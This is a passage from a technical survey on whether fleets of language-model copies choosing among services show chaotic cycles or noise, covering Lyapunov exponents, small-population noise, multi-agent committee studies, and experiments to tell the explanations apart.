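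Several of the language models tested by Zheng and colleagues had the same habit after a loss, but a large fleet of them might not visibly cycle. Suppose players repeat a winning move 50% of the time and otherwise switch at random. After a tie, they choose at random. After a loss, they make the switch described above 40% of the time and each of the other two choices 30% of the time. In a very large population of these players, any small deviation from equilibrium shrinks to about 7% of its size in one round, so the cycling would be too small to see unless something kept disturbing the population.

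### Cycles sustained by chance

In a small group, chance provides the disturbance, which can sustain a cycle that would otherwise die out. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) shows this with two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by a rule similar to Q-learning, updating after every N rounds. When N is finite, each player sees only a sample of the other's moves and the two keep cycling, whereas with infinite N they would know each other's strategies exactly and settle at the equilibrium.

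Galla's formula for small deviations shows why. With a memory loss of 0.01 and a sensitivity to payoffs of 0.1, each update rotates a deviation by about 3.3° and shrinks it by 0.8%. A full rotation takes 108 updates, after which 41% of the deviation remains. Sampling adds new deviations at every update, and old ones fade so slowly that the typical swing is nearly eight times as large as the noise from one update.

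*Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) finds that such cycles shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations between updates. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) notes that population size controls the noise in much the same way.

The effect could mislead anyone watching a small fleet. The earlier fleet of frozen copies with k = 3 settles at 50% when it is large. With 100 copies that choose independently, the share would typically be 7.6 points from 50% and would cross 50% in about 77% of rounds. With 10,000 copies, it would typically be 0.76 points away. The fleet with k = 6 would swing between about 7% and 93% at either size.

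### Telling chaos from noise

Chaotic motion has a positive Lyapunov exponent, λ, so a small difference between the shares of two fleets grows by a factor of e^λ per round on average. For frozen copies that react only to the last round's share, the exponent is the average of ln|F′(p)| along the fleet's path, where F is the reaction rule. The exponent is 0.69 for the chaotic example F(p) = 4p(1 − p), so small differences double each round on average. It is −0.93 for the fleet with k = 6, which swings widely even though a small difference shrinks to 39% of its size each round on average.

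A positive exponent alone does not show that a path is chaotic. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), which studies a single model whose output is fed back as its input, calls a path chaotic only if the exponent is positive and no repeating period appears.

Measuring the exponent by watching a fleet is much harder. If 10,000 copies choose independently near an even split, chance alone makes two identical fleets differ by about 0.7 percentage points. The difference cannot exceed 100 points and will usually stop growing around 50, so researchers can observe about six doublings at most. Chance also adds a new difference in every round. Restarting the fleet with the same random numbers may not prevent this, because rounding errors can make a model's output unpredictable even with fixed seeds, as *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) describes.

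Another method is to search one long record for times when the fleet came close to an earlier state, then check whether its path afterward diverged from the path it took the first time. If the share on A is spread evenly over a range of 90 points, the fleet comes within one point of a given earlier state about once in 45 rounds. If two numbers have to match, such as the shares on two of three services, it does so about once in 2,000 rounds, and with three numbers about once in 90,000. If the copies remember earlier rounds, even more numbers have to match.

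A fleet that chooses a service every minute completes about 120,000 rounds in 12 weeks. In that time, a typical frontier model version loses half its revenue share on OpenRouter, so the mixture of models may change before the record is long enough. If users reconsider their prompts monthly, a model in service for 16 months gives only 16 rounds, so claims of chaos in user selection are practically untestable with present models. For fast choices, it is more promising to measure the reaction rule on single copies and calculate the exponent, provided the test contexts resemble those in the running fleet.

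### Chaos measures applied to language models

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) is the closest existing study. Committees of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds, and each agent stated its preferences among three options in every round. The researchers averaged these preferences within each committee and measured the distance between the averages from different runs. Their index is the slope of the logarithm of that distance over rounds 3 to 20. Because it measures differences in the committee's preferences rather than differences between its texts, it resembles a measure of population shares, but for a very small population.

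In one set of experiments, the researchers controlled the software so that repeated runs were identical. When they then reworded or reformatted the scenario without changing its meaning, the committees' preferences diverged, often by enough to change the final decision. This is good evidence of sensitivity to small differences.

In another set of runs, Shimao and colleagues repeated the same prompts through commercial services at a sampling temperature of 0. For one scenario, the index ranged from 0.022 for identical agents without roles to 0.095 for a mixture of models without roles. At 0.095, the distance between two runs grows about fivefold over 17 rounds. However, two runs that drift apart at random, with distance growing as the square root of time, would give an index of about 0.05 without any amplification. Shimao and colleagues regard these repeated runs as weaker evidence of amplification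 and do not claim to have proved chaos in either set.

Sensitivity can also arise at a boundary between two stable outcomes, where a small difference can decide which one is reached. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports this pattern in 104 simulated economies. Away from the boundaries, behaviour was the same to three decimal places across random seeds, but at a boundary the seed determined the outcome. Unlike chaotic runs, which never settle, two runs near a boundary would separate quickly and then each settle.

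No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have estimated a Lyapunov exponent for the shares of a large population of language models. *Chaos in reason* (2026) applies the Lyapunov formula to numerical representations of sentences in one model's reasoning, so it measures differences between texts. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, follow pairs of models in debate and track their texts, style and stances. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) measures shares by comparing the popularity of options across parallel runs of 13 model populations, but it calculates how unpredictable the shares are, not an exponent.

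### Experiments that separate the explanations

You can learn more about the cause by changing one part of the system at a time than by only watching it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a fleet whose behavior is already swinging. These predictions are inferences from the models in earlier sections, and nobody seems to have run the full set of tests.

| Change | Fixed rule using the last round | Learning from a longer record | Selection by users | Correlation and social influence |
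|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all contexts, then show the latest delays | Swing continues | Swing restarts from the default choices | No direct effect | Past influence disappears; a new majority may form |
| Show an unchanging false report of the fleet, but real results of each copy's own searches | Swing stops at once | Copies keep adjusting to their own results | Slow drift continues | Stops if the report carried the influence; otherwise continues |
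| Add copies and capacity in proportion | Swing keeps its percentage size | Swing keeps its percentage size | Same path, with less chance variation | Fluctuations shrink only to a floor |
| Stagger decisions | Swing shrinks or stops | Overshooting shrinks; slow rotation can continue | Little effect | Copies stop swapping sides but can still converge |
| Replace 40% of copies with ones that choose at random | Swing ends if k = 6 | Swing shrinks, then the other copies adjust | Users begin to adopt or drop the new type | Shared fluctuations fall to 60% of their size |
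| Hold users' choices of model and prompt fixed | No effect | No effect | Drift stops | No effect |

Clearing the copies' contexts can show whether they use only the last round or a longer record. A less disruptive test gives two groups of copies the same final round but different earlier rounds. If the copies use only the last round, the two groups should choose alike. In a related test on one model's revisions, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) compared continuations from 60 matched states with and without the earlier dialogue. The model, GLM, escaped a repeating state 67% of the time without the dialogue, compared with 10% with it, but at most 5% of its attempts finally succeeded.

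Shortening the copies' memory is a further test. It can make copies that learn in a congestion game overshoot more, so a fleet that became steadier with less memory would be evidence against overshooting from fast learning. In the committees that Shimao and colleagues studied, reducing the memory from 15 past arguments to three made runs separate more slowly in all four scenarios tested.

False histories can have large effects. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which replacing most of an 80-round record with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. In a fleet, such a false report breaks the loop between the copies' choices and what they read, because it stays the same whatever they do. Lorè and colleagues both replayed fixed histories, to see how a message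 changed the next choice, and regenerated whole games, to see how an internal change to the model affected later rounds.

Changing the number of copies distinguishes chance from a shared rule. Chong and colleagues divide the variance of the net vote in the minority game by the number of players. This gives 1 for a group of any size if everyone tosses a coin, but their formula for copies that share a rule gives 3.25 for 11 copies and about 248 for 1,100. A group of 11 Gemini Pro copies scored 2.59. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) comes close to the necessary design, with populations of 16 to 128 agents that either saw or did not see the average opinion. But its populations updated only three times, too few to establish a cycle.

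### Live fleets and simulations

An operator could stagger decisions on a live fleet by adding short random delays, and mix in another model by changing how requests are assigned. A small test group would not be enough, as with tests of new checkpoints. The operator can also keep its own model and prompts fixed for a few weeks, though it cannot control other companies' choices. It could clear contexts between tasks without losing users' work.

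False reports are riskier because they could send real searches to a crowded service. It is safer to give extra copies real or altered contexts and record which service they would choose, without carrying out the search. This measures the reaction rule but cannot show how the fleet would respond to its own changed choices. In most cases, only a simulation makes it possible to vary N over a wide range, repeat a run from the same starting point or give every copy a false history.

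Even in simulation, restoring a starting point takes care. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times from the same random seed. The five restored runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a low failure rate and in 20 at a higher one, because the saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. A researcher comparing an altered fleet with the original run could mistake such a difference for an effect of the alteration. Restoring the fleet without changes and comparing that run with the original would reveal the error.
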